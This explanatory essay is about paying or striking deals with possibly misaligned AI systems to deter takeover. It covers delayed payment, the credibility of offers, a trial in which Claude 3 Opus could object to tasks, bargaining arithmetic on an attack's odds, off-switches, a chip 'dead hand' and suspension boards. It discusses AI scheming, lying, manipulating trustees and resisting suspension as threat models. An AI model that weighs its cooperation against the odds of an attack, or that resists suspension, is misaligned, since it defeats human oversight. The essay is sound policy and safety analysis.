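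The trustees prevent the AI from buying weapons directly with its pay, but a persuasive AI might talk them into a purchase they should refuse. The AI also depends on their honesty. Redwood Research admits that the legal system is not set up for such an arrangement and recommends choosing trustees who care about the mission.

Restrictions on how an AI system can spend a grant work less well if the system also has its own money. Suppose it was going to spend $400,000 of its savings on finding primes, and a foundation that funds only mathematics pays for the search instead. The system can now spend its own $400,000 on something else.

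*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely a system can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Payments that rank high on both seem most likely to help a takeover attempt. A system that only wants to run certain computations this week could accept a much safer payment, but it is probably less dangerous anyway.

### Payment after a delay

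Redwood Research expects the foundation to invest most of the money until the world is stable and people can check whether the system kept its side of the deal. Future researchers might have much better tools for inferring a system's motives from its weights and records, so the developer would have to preserve both. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* similarly proposes paying after advanced AI has transformed the economy, when checking would take very few resources.

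Until the system is paid, it cannot spend the money on an attack. It also has a stake in humans staying in control, because it would probably never be paid otherwise. However, it could cheat in ways that future tools would not detect, or expect a later AI system to reward it for helping with a takeover.

A long delay makes the payment nearly worthless to an impatient system. If $1 earns 5% a year for 20 years, it grows to $2.65. A system that discounts the future at 5% a year values this at $1 today, but one that discounts at 20% values it at about 7 cents. Either system would value the payment even less if it doubted that the money would arrive.

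### Whether a system would believe the offer

Developers often deceive AI systems in safety tests, and they control much of what a system sees. As Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out, a system might therefore reasonably suspect that a deal was another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that developers announce a special phrase and allow it only in messages they have verified as honest. Models could learn what the phrase meant from their training data, but they would still have to trust the developer not to misuse it.

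Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes at least one small trial, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000.

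But the money changed the model's behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The trial shows that a model may respond to an offer, but it is poor evidence that payment was the reason. It is also weak evidence of how a system would behave if it had a real chance of taking power.

Badly designed offers could encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might lead a model to scheme and save the evidence. Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a promise to pay a system enough to make up for whatever it gives up by helping. That promise would pay a ruthless system more than one reluctant to hurt people, because the ruthless system gives up more by cooperating.

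Finnveden also advises against deterring, punishing or threatening AI systems to make them behave well. This seems to conflict with Salib and Goldstein's use of penalties. A fine for breaking the conditions of a property right is easier to defend than a threat against a system that never had any rights, because a system with property rights can keep what it earned by obeying. Without any penalties, though, it is hard to see what would make a system follow its duties when it gained from breaking them.

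Barnett objects that a promise of payment is not credible unless the law secures the system's property. He asks the reader to imagine being a human created by aliens in a laboratory. The aliens promise to reward anyone who admits to having goals the aliens dislike, but they will freeze that person and pay only after reviving them later. Most people would keep quiet. Even if the aliens are honest, being frozen also stops people from pursuing their goals in the meantime.

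Shlegeris agrees that legal enforcement would help but thinks Barnett overstates the difference. People often make deals without being sure a court could make the other side pay, and a legislature could also withdraw an AI system's rights. This seems right. Rights would make a system more confident of being paid, but not certain, and how much that matters depends on how much the system wants.

### How much would be enough

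Suppose a system could attack and win all the world's resources, but would end up with nothing if it failed. The alternative is a promised share, and it would also get nothing if humans broke the promise. A system that values each unit of resources equally accepts only if

share offered > chance that an attack succeeds / chance that humans keep the promise

A system with diminishing returns gains less from each additional unit. Suppose it values a share at the square root of that share, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much to it. It then needs only the square of the fraction above. If an attack has a 10% chance of success and the promise is certain to be kept, this system needs just over 1% of everything, while a system that values each unit equally needs more than 10%.

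| Chance that an attack succeeds | Each unit valued equally, promise certain | Each unit valued equally, promise 25% likely | Diminishing returns, promise certain | Diminishing returns, promise 25% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 1% | 16% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 30% | 30% | No share is enough | 9% | No share is enough |

The 25% figure follows Finnveden's example, in which humans have a 50% chance of keeping their word and the system halves the offer's value again because it cannot fully trust the evidence. Diminishing returns greatly reduce what humans must offer for peace when an attack is unlikely to succeed, as with the early systems Redwood Research has in mind. They do not help if the attack is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay.

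Some systems might want so little that promises hardly matter. If a millionth of the world's resources would mostly satisfy a system that had helped people, Finnveden expects that someone would probably provide it out of gratitude. It is also hard to tell how much a system wants, because one with modest wants has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal, and a very ambitious one has a reason to seem modest.

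Finnveden roughly estimates what could happen if a leading developer promised 10% of its equity for payments to AI systems. The estimate starts with a 15% chance that the promise changes one system's mind, then halves this because other systems might have cooperated anyway. Cooperation would lower the risk of a takeover by about 17 percentage points in a world where AI systems are often secretly misaligned. Finnveden gives that world a 20% chance and applies a further factor of 55%, because people might discover the problem without a deal. The result is

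0.15 × 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.2 × 0.55 ≈ 0.0014

or about 0.14 percentage points. Finnveden warns against taking the numbers at face value, but thinks a benefit of this size would justify more work on the idea.

A developer may also be unable to offer what the system wants. The taxonomy of barriers says that one company cannot bind its government, let alone future generations, and recommends considering deals that both sides can complete soon. It adds that AI systems might improve so quickly that there is almost no time when deals are both necessary and large enough to prevent a takeover.

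### Stronger human defences

Limits on AI wealth are one way to keep people from falling too far behind. Salib and Goldstein also suggest making people harder to defeat. They argue that even an unreliable off-switch for dangerous AI systems would help, because it would make an attack riskier.

In the bargaining model, a system with a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources can expect to get 72% of the original total by attacking. An off-switch that works half the time cuts its chance of winning to 45% and its expected share to 36%. If it already owns 40%, it no longer gains by attacking.

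But the switch also makes it easier for humans to attack. Their expected share from war rises from 8% to 44%. If the AI system owned 60% of everything, humans would own 40% and would now gain by starting a war. Defences that cannot shut anyone down, such as repairing software flaws and stockpiling medicines, carry less of this risk, though people who fear retaliation less may still be more willing to attack.

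Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. They compare it to the Soviet Union's nuclear "dead hand". Triggering it would destroy something that AI systems value much more than people do, so an attacker would gain less from winning. They think the harm to people might be modest because most ordinary computing uses older hardware.

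That cost would probably grow as hospitals, power companies and armies came to depend on AI. Many phones and ordinary servers use chips from the same advanced factories. The threat would also do little to deter a system that had stockpiled processors, which can run for years, or that could build new factories after winning.

The greatest danger is a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. An automatic system would act without such a judgement. If it had a 0.5% chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 22%. Requiring human approval would reduce this risk, but an attacker could try to deceive, bribe or kill the people in charge. Rival governments and terrorists would also have a new target.

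### Suspending a rich system

An off-switch that lets people suspend a single system and later restart it avoids many of these dangers. Alexander and Simon argue that suspending an AI system would restrict its liberty but not its right to continued existence. Liberty would be a lesser right, which the government could limit through a fair procedure, as American law already does to people through quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment.

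Under one tentative proposal, a trusted AI system without personhood would monitor other AI systems and temporarily suspend any that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent the suspended system had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board would regularly review any decision to keep the system suspended, and the government might have to justify each extension. Researchers might try to retrain the system in the meantime.

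A legal guarantee that suspension is temporary gives an AI system less to lose by accepting it, which could be enough to keep the system from resisting. Anthropic has already committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so preserving weights seems affordable. But for a system that is never switched back on, preservation may be no better than deletion, and a system with urgent goals could lose a great deal in a few months.

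The monitor would also make mistakes. Suppose one system in a thousand is dangerous, and the monitor suspends 99% of dangerous systems and 1% of harmless ones. Only about 9% of the suspended systems would be dangerous. People might accept this because suspension is reversible, but harmless systems would need quick reviews, and perhaps compensation, to keep trusting the arrangement.

Alexander and Simon's argument may apply to few of the systems that Salib and Goldstein worry about most. Alexander and Simon's suggested criteria for AI personhood include a robust inclination to act morally, so a system that could not be aligned would probably have no right to continued existence. For AI systems that act through companies, they say the problem is already solved, because governments create companies and can dissolve them. Dissolving a company would cut a system off from property in the company's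 name, but the program could keep running on someone else's computers.

Suspending an AI system does not stop its money from being spent. Employees could continue a project the system had already paid for, and its agent could hire more people. A court that suspended a rich system would therefore also have to freeze its accounts, except for the money needed to pay for storage and a lawyer.
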